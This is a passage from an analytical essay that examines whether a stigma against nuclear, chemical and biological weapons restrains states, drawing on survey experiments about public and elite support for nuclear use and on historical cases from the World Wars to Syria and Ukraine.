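Trump ruled out nuclear use in one war while his officials planned to make it more feasible in others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the under-secretary of defence for policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review of nuclear policy. But the Pentagon was conducting a smaller, closely held one. In *Trump's Nuclear Review* (2026), Edelman, Creedon and colleagues, several of whom had recommended such a review, still expected it to have significant implications.

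Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, described its direction at a conference in August. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby wants "rationally employable, limited options" for regional wars, which probably means more kinds of short-range, low-yield weapons. He argued that the large strikes in existing plans could cause a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, that a president would refuse to carry them out. The stated policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons is to stay the same.

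Dulles had also complained that the country owned weapons it could not use, but he blamed world opinion, whereas Colby talks about cost, credibility and escalation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) quotes another statement, in which he wants a strategy "rationally tied" to American interests that are not a matter of survival. He talks as if he believes that presidents hold back when the material consequences would be out of proportion to the interests at stake, though a defence official might talk this way at a military conference whatever he believed.

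Correll says that the purpose is deterrence and that more tactical weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own. The review's critics worry that the United States will come to rely on threatening to start a nuclear war. Both outcomes are possible, and the plans don't show which is likelier. The Arms Control Association notes that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories in case China invaded Taiwan. The review was still under way on 2 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

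Acquiring such weapons would not show that the stigma on using them had weakened, because the United States owned thousands of small nuclear weapons during the Cold War and never used them. But if a future president has a small, accurate nuclear weapon that commanders agree would work, and an enemy who cannot retaliate, it will be much harder to explain a refusal by saying the weapon had no military use, an explanation that has complicated every case since Korea.

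## Do citizens and officials share the aversion, and does public opinion reach decisions?

Dulles complained in 1953 that world opinion kept the United States from using an atomic bomb, and Nixon thought that using one in Vietnam would cause an uproar at home and abroad. Neither could check how people would react, but researchers have since tried to do so by describing hypothetical wars to people and asking what their government should do. If most people don't share the aversion, some leaders who held back for fear of the voters may have misjudged them, and a future leader who reads the surveys may be less afraid.

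### How the experiments work

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as the weapon, and give each respondent one version at random. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the detail that changed.

Ordinary polls are harder to interpret. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but by 2015 only 46 per cent thought they had been the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, adds that 22.7 per cent of Americans in late 1945 wished Truman had quickly used many more bombs, compared with 2.9 per cent in 2015. These declines could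 mean that a taboo had developed, but Japan had also become an ally, and the pollsters had not asked people to choose between bombing a city and sending American soldiers to die in an invasion.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent compares pairs of options in which several features vary at random. Researchers then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support on average across the combinations. This shows how much of one thing people will give up for another, such as how much extra risk of failure they will accept to avoid a particular weapon.

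### Military advantage and revenge

In *Atomic Aversion*, an early and influential survey experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to consider nuclear and conventional strikes on an al-Qaeda affiliate. Respondents became much more willing to use nuclear weapons as the nuclear strike's advantage in destroying the target grew. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few of the features of a taboo. Most opponents seemed to fear a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear concerns material consequences, so much of the opposition wasn't evidence of stigma either.

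*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tried to put people in Truman's position. In July 2015, a sample of Americans read a mock news article, described in detail in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but loses 10,000 soldiers and its advance stalls. The president can push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

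| Version of the attack on Mashhad | Respondents who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilians killed | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilians killed | 47.7% |

The researchers also asked people whether they would approve of the strike if the president ordered it, regardless of their own preference. Just over 59 per cent approved of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million.

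The first two rows of the table are the experiment's closest test of stigma, because the death toll is the same and only the weapon differs. Describing the weapon as "nuclear" lowered support by about 11 percentage points, but a majority still favoured the strike. Raising the death toll twentyfold lowered support by only another 8 points.

The desire for revenge seems to explain part of the result. Stanford News reports that people who favoured the death penalty for murderers were more likely to support nuclear use, and that most supporters of the strike thought the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Women were at least as willing as men to use the bomb. In another version, respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader without political power. According to Preble, 41.1 per cent took the deal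 and 40.3 per cent still chose to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. The deal would also have ended the war without an invasion, so military need can't explain the 40.3 per cent.

### Reminders of the law and the victims

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the conventional-bombing part of the Iran experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that 80 per cent of the study's respondents knew that international law forbids targeting civilians. Of those who knew, 45 per cent preferred to bomb the city, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't. If both figures cover the whole sample, roughly half of all respondents still preferred to bomb.

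Nobody assigned knowledge of the law at random in that comparison, so people who know the Geneva Conventions may also be better educated or less vengeful. The order of the questions provides stronger evidence. According to a summary by UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, people asked to think about law and ethics first were much less likely to support the attack, whatever they knew or believed beforehand.

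In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published debate with Carpenter and Montgomery, Sagan and Valentino restate their view that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is "shallow". The two sets of results are compatible. About 80 per cent of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents agreed that targeting civilians is always wrong, but many people seem to need a reminder before they apply that belief to a war. The two sides disagree largely about whether anyone would remind them in a real crisis. Carpenter thinks someone would. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) argues that human rights groups and generals would invoke the Geneva Conventions, and that support for killing civilians would be much lower than in a survey. But politicians and broadcasters would presumably also be reminding people of the American dead.

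This norm protects civilians from any weapon, so Carpenter and Montgomery's results don't show that people regard nuclear weapons as a category apart.

Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* describes two other experiments, which Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran in 2018. In one, some respondents read vivid descriptions of what nuclear and conventional weapons do to a city and its people. In the other, some read about the risk of nuclear retaliation. Both kinds of information lowered support for a nuclear strike. The descriptions made respondents more sympathetic to the victims and less inclined to blame them for their government's actions, but also made respondents think about a similar attack at home, so their motives were partly moral and partly self-interested. Respondents were also more willing to accept a nuclear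 attack when the president made the decision than when they had to make it themselves, though the vivid descriptions reduced their support for the president too.

Without such descriptions, many of Koch and Wells's respondents, and sometimes a majority, were willing to use nuclear weapons. Koch and Wells call the taboo fragile, if it exists at all, and like Paul prefer to call it a tradition of non-use.

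Researchers running these experiments may influence the attitudes they are trying to measure. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen examine whether surveys about war crimes change how sensitive people are to the laws of war, or even what they think those laws say. If a questionnaire presents destroying a city as one of two respectable options, some respondents may infer that it is legal.

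### Other countries

In *Kettles of hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) tested whether Americans' views on nuclear use are unusual by surveying people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. The British were the least willing to support nuclear use. Across the surveys, support depended partly on how effective nuclear weapons were compared with the alternatives, and it fell as expected civilian deaths rose. People who valued compatriots' lives well above foreigners' lives, or who believed strongly in retribution, tended to answer differently from others.

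People also judge nuclear use by who is responsible for it. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) cites research by Joshua Schwartz finding that Americans are much more likely to call nuclear use unacceptable when an adversary does it than when the United States does. If people apply the stigma mainly to their enemies, it won't do much to restrain their own government.

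Their own study, a survey rather than an experiment, questioned 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023. It asked about views that favour deterrence, such as approval of American nuclear retaliation for attacks on allies, and views that favour disarmament, such as support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In every country a majority held some views of each kind, as did majorities of veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who worked on policy. This mix of views may explain why 65 per cent of Americans in one survey wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons by treaty while nearly 60 per cent in another would approve of using them on Iran.

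Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco used a survey experiment to compare Russian opinion before and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their 2025 study, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, found that support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had not changed significantly, despite years of nuclear threats from Moscow. Disapproval of nuclear use was about as strong in an imagined conflict over Crimea as in one over the Baltic states.

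Smetana and Onderco think two changes may have cancelled each other out. Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more afraid that NATO would retaliate. If they are right, the stigma has weakened and fear has taken its place, so support for nuclear use could rise if Russians came to believe that NATO would not respond. It is hard to be confident about any of this because Russians have reasons to be careful about what they tell pollsters during a war.

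### Six weapons compared

Most of these experiments compare nuclear weapons with conventional ones. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) compares six types of weapon in a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults, recruited online in January 2023 with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the American military was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strike had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then chose one from each pair.

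| Change to the strike, other features held equal | Effect on approval (points on the five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| From conventional to cyber weapons | +0.06 (may be due to chance) |
| From conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| From conventional to chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| From conventional to biological weapons | −0.76 |
| From conventional to nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
| From "some" to "many" deaths | −0.33 |
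| From "some" to "a massive amount of" deaths | −0.57 |
| From a 65% to a 95% chance of success | +0.18 |

Respondents' ratings suggest they cared more about the weapon than about casualties, although they said they cared most about casualties. The number of deaths was very important to 71.4 per cent of them, and the weapon was very important to 57.6 per cent. But switching from a conventional weapon to a nuclear, biological or chemical one lowered their approval more than going from some deaths to a massive number. Using a nuclear weapon also lowered approval about five times as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of success raised it.

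Cohen's d, another way to express such differences, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gaps between the three weapons of mass destruction and conventional or cyber weapons were medium to large, above 0.5. The gaps between nuclear weapons and chemical (0.14) or biological (0.12) weapons were small. Cluster munitions fell between the two groups, but people treated them more like conventional weapons.

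In 76 per cent of choices, Allison and colleagues' respondents preferred a non-nuclear strike with only moderate odds of success to a nuclear strike that would very probably succeed. Press, Sagan and Valentino found something very different. This may be partly because Allison and colleagues offered a wider range of alternatives, and partly because their imagined enemies, China and Russia, had nuclear weapons and could have retaliated with them.

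Fear of retaliation could therefore explain some of what looks like stigma. Allison and colleagues asked respondents whether China would launch a significant counterattack, and the answers hardly varied with how much people liked the weapon. 87.1 per cent expected a counterattack after a conventional strike and 87.6 per cent after a chemical one. People thought retaliation more likely after a biological attack than after a nuclear one, though they disliked nuclear weapons more. But the researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be. Someone who expects China to retaliate in kind has a good material reason to treat a nuclear strike differently from a conventional one.

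Respondents may also have imagined different death tolls for the two weapons. "Many" deaths may suggest a hundred thousand people when the weapon is nuclear, but a few hundred when it is a conventional raid on a factory. Going from some deaths to a massive number lowered approval by 0.72 points for conventional weapons but by only 0.30 for nuclear ones, perhaps because people had already assumed that a nuclear strike would kill a great many. Approval of nuclear strikes also started so low that it had less room to fall. The Iran experiment gave the same exact death toll for both weapons and found a gap of 11 percentage points. It is probably the better guide to how much the nuclear label adds by itself, at least in a war with a country that has no nuclear weapons.

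Researchers haven't settled which weapons people are most averse to. Allison and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, led by Smetana in 2023, found a stronger aversion to chemical than to nuclear weapons, perhaps because people associate gas with "rogue" states. They also cite a 2022 study by Blair, Chu and Schwartz, who concluded that many people who say they oppose chemical weapons are insincere.

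### Whether officials listen to the public

Voters don't decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so their views matter only if officials share them or pay attention to them. Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested that elites might not think very differently from the public. Later research has found significant gaps between elites and the public, and some of it shows a strong aversion among elites even where a nuclear strike would bring a major military advantage. The reluctance of officials in Pauly's wargames is more consistent with this later research than with the Iran survey.

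As evidence that officials do pay attention to public opinion, Allison and colleagues cite an experiment by Michal Smetana and three co-authors (2025). In late 2024 and early 2025, the team surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, as well as 420 American and 406 British government employees who worked on policy and were recruited online. Participants imagined being the national security adviser to their president or prime minister and read a series of intelligence memoranda. Some read that more than 80 per cent of the public supported using nuclear weapons, and others that the same share opposed it.

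In the first scenario, Iran ignores a warning and attacks American or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The adviser can recommend a nuclear strike, which is very likely to destroy Iran's chemical weapons, or a conventional strike, which has a moderate chance of doing so but would kill fewer bystanders. In another scenario, Pakistan drops four small nuclear bombs on Indian forces in Kashmir, and the adviser has to judge what India will do.

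| Share answering "likely" when the public opposed / supported nuclear use | American employees | British employees | British parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: I would advise a nuclear strike | 34% / 57% | 26% / 42% | 19% / 35% |
| Iran: our leader would prefer a nuclear strike | 48% / 67% | 37% / 59% | 23% / 36% |
| India: its prime minister would prefer nuclear retaliation | 61% / 82% | 58% / 83% | 64% / 77% |

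Public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear strike on Iran by 16 to 23 percentage points. The results for government employees are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect among parliamentarians was similar in size but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, probably because so few took part. There was much weaker evidence that public opinion changed what respondents expected of their leader.

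Public opinion has a similar influence on decisions about conventional force. In earlier experiments, public support raised Israeli parliamentarians' backing for strikes on Lebanon by 16 points and American officers' backing for operations in Somalia by 15 points.

In the remaining scenario, North Korea fires two nuclear missiles at an American or British carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan. Public support raised willingness to advise nuclear retaliation by only 9 to 11 points. The effect was statistically significant for the British employees but not for the American employees or the parliamentarians.

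Public opinion probably mattered less here because the case for nuclear use already looked stronger. More respondents favoured it than in the Iran scenario, most nuclear powers' plans provide for it, and North Korea might have had more weapons to fire. Public disapproval can change only fairly close decisions, and once an enemy has used nuclear weapons, many advisers may not think the decision is close. They may also feel that a nuclear reply is less disgraceful because the enemy has already broken the taboo. The experiment can't separate these reasons because the two scenarios differ in several ways.

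The answers about India suggest that public opinion also affects whether others believe a nuclear threat. Governments therefore have a reason to encourage support for nuclear use even if they hope never to use the weapons. Some of Russia's recent threats appeared only in Russian-language media and seem to have been meant for Russians. NATO has a campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" of its members' citizens. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty are trying to turn the same citizens against nuclear weapons.

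### From a questionnaire to a crisis

People might be more or less willing to use nuclear weapons in a real war than in a survey. Sagan and Valentino consider their experiment a conservative test because they could not recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. Anger would probably raise real support. But the Iran story gave respondents exact death tolls and left out the possibility that allies would leave or radiation would drift across a border. In a real crisis, experts would argue publicly about all of these, and the doubts would probably lower support. The experiments are better evidence of what changes people's minds than of how many would support a particular strike.

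The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. Many people will choose it if the alternative is the deaths of a large number of American soldiers. The experiments are also evidence against the idea that people care only about results, since the type of weapon affected support in both the Iran experiment and the conjoint experiment.

For a president, approval after the fact may matter more than what people would have chosen beforehand. In Sagan and Valentino's survey, 47.7 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranians, but 59 per cent would have approved of it once the president had ordered it. A president who expected the same reaction would have little to fear from the average voter. After an attack that had killed thousands of soldiers, a president who held back from using nuclear weapons might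 even lose votes at the next election.

Polls of the average voter may still understate the opposition a leader would face for using nuclear weapons. They give equal weight to someone who would mildly approve and someone who would march on Washington in protest, and Nixon seems to have worried about the marchers. They also leave out foreign governments, whose reaction worried American officials during the Korean War at least as much as the reaction of American voters did.

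Leaders' beliefs about public opinion can also restrain them, even if those beliefs are wrong. Smetana's experiment used fictional polls, so it is about the effect of such beliefs. If officials have held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they assume the public would be horrified, accurate surveys showing otherwise could make nuclear use a little more likely.

Leaders sometimes ignore public opinion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *More Americans Oppose Than Support US Strikes Against Iran* reports that more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them in a poll taken on 20–23 June 2025. President Trump announced the strikes on the evening of 21 June, while the poll was still under way. The strikes were conventional, though, and a nuclear attack would probably have brought much stronger protests.

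## Did states give up only chemical and biological weapons they did not need?

The usefulness of gas is easier to judge than that of nuclear weapons, because armies have used gas on a large scale and counted the results. States have also gone further in giving up chemical weapons than nuclear ones. In 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, reported that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Campaigners can cite this as proof that stigma can disarm great powers, but realists can reply that the weapons those powers destroyed were of little use to them.

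### The case that gas is a poor weapon

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Collections* (2020), a series on his blog ACOUP, that strong armies gave up gas because it doesn't work for them. He draws on Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned for decades against chemical and biological weapons. Meselson presented *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (1990) at a conference held to promote a ban, so he had a reason to persuade governments that they would lose little by signing one.

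The argument starts with how well soldiers can be protected from chemical weapons. A well-fitted mask completely protects the eyes and lungs, and a suit, gloves and overboots protect the skin, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Devereaux puts the price of a mask and suit at about $500, less than the price of a soldier's rifle.

Gas is formidable against unprotected people. Meselson estimates that in common conditions of light wind, one ton of the nerve agent sarin, delivered by about 300 heavy artillery shells, would cause heavy casualties over a square kilometre of open ground. The same effect would take about five tons of mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Changes in weather or terrain can alter these amounts by a factor of ten.

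Invented numbers show how much depends on the masks. Suppose a ton of gas injures 100 soldiers without protection but only 5 with it, while a ton of high explosive injures 60 either way. If *u* is the share of soldiers without protection, gas does more harm only when

100*u* + 5(1 − *u*) > 60,

which requires *u* to be above about 58 per cent. An attacker who expects most of the enemy to have masks should fire explosives instead. Gas also cannot destroy the enemy's tanks and guns.

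An army can still use gas to slow its enemy down by forcing soldiers to wear hot, clumsy protective clothing. Meselson compares wearing the American suit to a temperature rise of 10 degrees Fahrenheit. But Devereaux points out that modern armies try to win by moving faster than the enemy can react, and that an army has to cross any ground it contaminates. Sarin clears quickly, but it is expensive and hard to store.

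The First World War supports the utility argument, though less clearly than Devereaux suggests. Armies used about 100,000 tons of chemical agents, which caused about 3 per cent of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front. Devereaux says these figures clearly show that a ton of high explosive did more than a ton of gas. But Meselson compares German ammunition orders with British casualties in 1917 and 1918 and finds that gas shells and explosive shells were about equally effective. For more than a year, only Germany had mustard gas, yet it gained no obvious advantage in battle, which is better evidence for the utility argument. The official British history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

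Devereaux also notes that the United States, Russia and China accepted the ban on gas but have stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. He infers that they decided based on how effective the weapons were and that "morality was never at issue".

That conclusion is too strong. Gas is probably less useful than landmines, but it also carries more disgrace, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. Devereaux accepts that a government using gas would lose diplomatic support and might demoralise its own soldiers, who don't want to use inhumane weapons. Both losses come largely from stigma. But if he is right about the military value of gas, they made no difference, because strong armies would not have used it anyway.

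### Where gas has worked

In *Long Ignored* (2017), Cross, a former American intelligence analyst, disputes the idea that gas is obsolete. Cross lists governments that used chemical or biological weapons against badly equipped opponents, including Spain in Morocco in the 1920s, Italy in Ethiopia, Egypt in Yemen, and Iraq. In the 1970s the white-minority government of Rhodesia secretly poisoned guerrillas with farm and industrial chemicals. According to Rhodesian sources, the poisons at times caused more guerrilla casualties than the army did, though Cross leaves open whether those sources are reliable.

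Gas is also useful in sieges. O'Brien and Stein (2018) explain in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* why the Syrian government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. An army with unguided artillery may need 147 heavy shells to destroy a medium-sized building, and most of the people sheltering inside may survive. Gas seeps indoors and sinks into basements and tunnels. It also terrifies civilians, which served President Bashar al-Assad's strategy of punishing the areas where rebels lived.

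It is less clear how much chemical weapons helped Iraq in its war with Iran. Writing in 1990, Meselson thought they had only a minor effect on the outcome, partly because Iran reported few gas casualties. Robert Bunker, in a 2019 study for the U.S. Army War College, cites a 1991 CIA estimate of more than 50,000 Iranian casualties from chemical weapons. Even if that estimate is right, the weapons may not have affected the outcome much, because Iran was also short of arms, spare parts and trained officers.

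These cases fit Devereaux's argument better than they might seem to. He accepts that gas can help one weak army against another, and Meselson observes that every force attacked with gas since 1918 initially lacked masks. Devereaux thinks strong armies don't need gas even against weak enemies, because they have precision weapons and better training. This explanation is convincing for the American army of 1991, but less so for earlier armies that lacked precision weapons and fought enemies in caves and tunnels.

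### The Second World War

Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had poison gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it systematically on the European battlefield. Japan did use it in China, against troops who had few masks and could not retaliate. Moral horror at gas cannot explain Germany's restraint. Cross points out that Germany was using poison gas to murder civilians in its camps.

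Fear of reprisal is the usual explanation. Winston Churchill in 1942 and Franklin Roosevelt in 1943 publicly promised to answer gas with gas, and Meselson notes that they threatened massive attacks on or near cities. German leaders may have overestimated the danger. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but according to post-war testimony, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too.

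Meselson thinks fear of reprisal does not adequately explain why gas was not used, because military staffs seldom wanted to use it. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators that gas was not considered useful compared with other munitions. A captured general had good reason to play down his interest in gas, but British planners gave similar advice in secret. When German flying bombs were hitting London in 1944, Churchill asked them whether gas would help, and they replied that it was unlikely to be more effective than high-explosive bombs.

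Churchill had told his staff that it was absurd to consider morality when everyone had used gas in the previous war. Their answer did not convince him, but he wrote that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". If he meant this literally, he might have overruled either group alone, so it took both the stigma and the military advice to stop him. Stigma would then have been decisive, even though the generals also had their own reasons to object. But this was a quip he made just after losing an argument, and the planners' military objections might have been enough without the stigma.

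Britain had been readier to use gas in 1940, when it planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. The plan fits poorly with the taboo explanation, because British leaders were prepared to use gas first, and with the utility explanation, because they expected it to work against men crowded on a beach. They seem to have changed their view of gas once the danger was great enough, as realists would predict.

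The Pacific war is a harder case for the utility argument. By 1945 Japanese soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels, and Japan had little power to strike American cities. In May, General George Marshall, the US army's chief of staff, suggested using gas on the last pockets of resistance on outlying islands. He mentioned public opinion as an obstacle, but thought the government could deal with it. The United States never used gas against Japan, but the war ended less than three months after Marshall's suggestion, so his idea was never fully tested. Still, he evidently thought gas would be useful and that its reputation was a problem.

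The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offers another explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compares gas with two other practices that governments tried to limit between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. A 1936 agreement required submarines to get a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship. Germany broke the rule the day Britain declared war, and the United States abandoned it within hours of Pearl Harbor. The submarine rule was at least as precise as the ban on gas, and both sides could retaliate, yet only the restraint on gas lasted.

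Legro attributes the difference to military culture, each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German naval officers believed in sinking merchant ships, so they pushed for it. Army officers in several countries saw gas as a nuisance that didn't fit the war they planned to fight, so they neglected it and advised against using it. This explains why governments that held back from using gas could still use other weapons ruthlessly.

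The other causes may have worked through military culture rather than separately from it. Officers may have disliked gas because it had disappointed them in 1918, because they considered it dishonourable, or because politicians had given them no money to prepare for it. In the last two cases, stigma would have contributed to their dislike, as it may have contributed to the American army's unreadiness to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Legro's comparison is good evidence that the armed forces' advice mattered, but it does not show how much stigma shaped that advice.

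### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had asked for a review that spring. Laird, the State Department and the president's science advisers favoured ending the offensive biological programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

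Nixon's advisers mainly argued that the United States did not need biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

But American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from an aircraft could infect people over a very large area. Meselson, who lobbied Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw this as a reason to renounce the weapons. He argued that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, and that those countries were learning how to do it from the American programme. The United States would therefore gain materially if everyone regarded biological weapons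 as illegitimate. This argument for creating a stigma assumes that the weapons might work.

Nixon also wanted to improve his government's image. Protests were growing against the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a site in Utah where the army tested nerve gas, and in 1969 a nerve gas leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa revealed that the United States was storing the gas there. Nixon could win some credit by renouncing biological weapons, which he did not expect to use.

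All three motives favoured the same decision, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. We can learn more from the weapons Nixon kept. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that international law already prohibited tear gas and herbicides in war. The United States went on using both in Vietnam, where, Meselson notes, its forces used tear gas to make ordinary weapons more effective. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, renounced first use of tear gas and herbicides in 1975, with some exceptions, but by then American troops had left the war.

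So Nixon's decision mostly supports the utility argument. Without the concern about image, he might have let the biological programme lapse quietly. A public renunciation was more useful to other countries because it made an international ban easier to negotiate, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed that convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who left for the United States in 1992, estimated the total workforce at about 60,000. That is one insider's figure, but other evidence leaves no doubt that the programme was huge. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and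 killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Cross, President Boris Yeltsin ended the programme in 1992.

Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, yet they disagreed about whether biological weapons were worth having. Proponents of the utility argument therefore can't assume that biological weapons were useless in themselves. Soviet leaders may have wanted them for a long war after a nuclear exchange, or they may have listened to institutes that wanted more money. Soviet leaders also suspected that the Americans had kept a secret programme.

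Stigma did not stop the Soviet Union from researching and possessing biological weapons, and it only partly influenced what the state said about them. Soviet leaders clearly didn't believe that making these weapons was wrong. They spent heavily to hide the programme, but some of the consequences they feared from exposure were material. The United States might have restarted its own programme, and because the convention has no inspection system, a state that cheated in secret could still benefit from its rivals' restraint.

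Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons secret, and a weapon the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter. If they had wanted the weapons mainly as a deterrent, they would have had reason to hint at them, as governments with undeclared nuclear weapons sometimes do. Instead, they gave up deterrence to keep the appearance of compliance. Stigma probably contributed to that choice, but so did the military advantage of surprise.

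### Syria and the threat of force

In 2012 President Barack Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes but asked Congress to approve them, and it was doubtful that Congress would. In September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would join the chemical weapons treaty and surrender its stocks. Foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by the following summer.

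Assad made a real concession when he gave up his chemical weapons. Cross traces the Syrian programme to a fear of defeat by Israel, and sarin was also useful at home. The immediate cause of the concession was the threat of force. By the definition used here, that threat was a social cost, because other weapons had killed far more people without prompting one, though realists may count it as a material cost.

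Russia also helped disarm Syria, its ally, though it may have cared mainly about preventing an American attack. Obama's difficulty in winning support for a military strike shows that this kind of punishment is unreliable. Even governments that condemned the chemical attack were reluctant to fight over it.

The deal only partly worked. Syria held back some weapons, and its forces dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical, on rebel areas from 2014. In April 2017 they used sarin in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. American intelligence agencies judged that the government was responding to a rebel offensive that threatened key infrastructure, and an American official said the army was short of men. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield two days after the attack. After another chemical attack in April 2018, it struck Syria again, together with Britain and France.

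O'Brien and Stein argue that Assad could predict how limited such strikes would be, because American leaders did not want to fight the Russian forces in Syria and the chemical programme was probably spread over many sites. Gas was more useful to him when his army was short of men, and he could expect less punishment once Russia was protecting the regime. He was also so isolated by then that further condemnation could do him little harm. Rhodesia's leaders, already under sanctions, had been in a similar position, and Cross finds no evidence that they even discussed how foreigners would react.

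Assad still denied using gas, and Bunker describes continuing deception to protect the chemical programme. The stigma seems to have affected how Syria used gas, and for a time how much it kept, more than whether it used gas.

### Chemical agents in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a better test than Syria of whether gas is useful in modern war, because it involves a great power and two large armies, while Syria was a weak state fighting rebels. Ukraine, the OPCW, Western governments and Russia make very different claims about the use of gas in Ukraine.

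The largest figures come from Ukraine itself. Its Ministry of Defence counted more than 13,300 cases of Russian chemical agent use between the full-scale invasion in February 2022 and mid-2026 (*Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield*). The ministry describes this use as mostly episodic in 2023 and much more intense from 2024. Ukraine's count had passed 14,000 by November 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News (*Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

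Most of these cases involve tear gas or substances that nobody has identified. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* reports that Ukraine recorded 323 cases in one month of autumn 2024 but identified the chemical in only 15, because it lacked detectors and sending specialists to the front was dangerous. According to the Ukrainian military, at least three soldiers had died from gas attacks by then.

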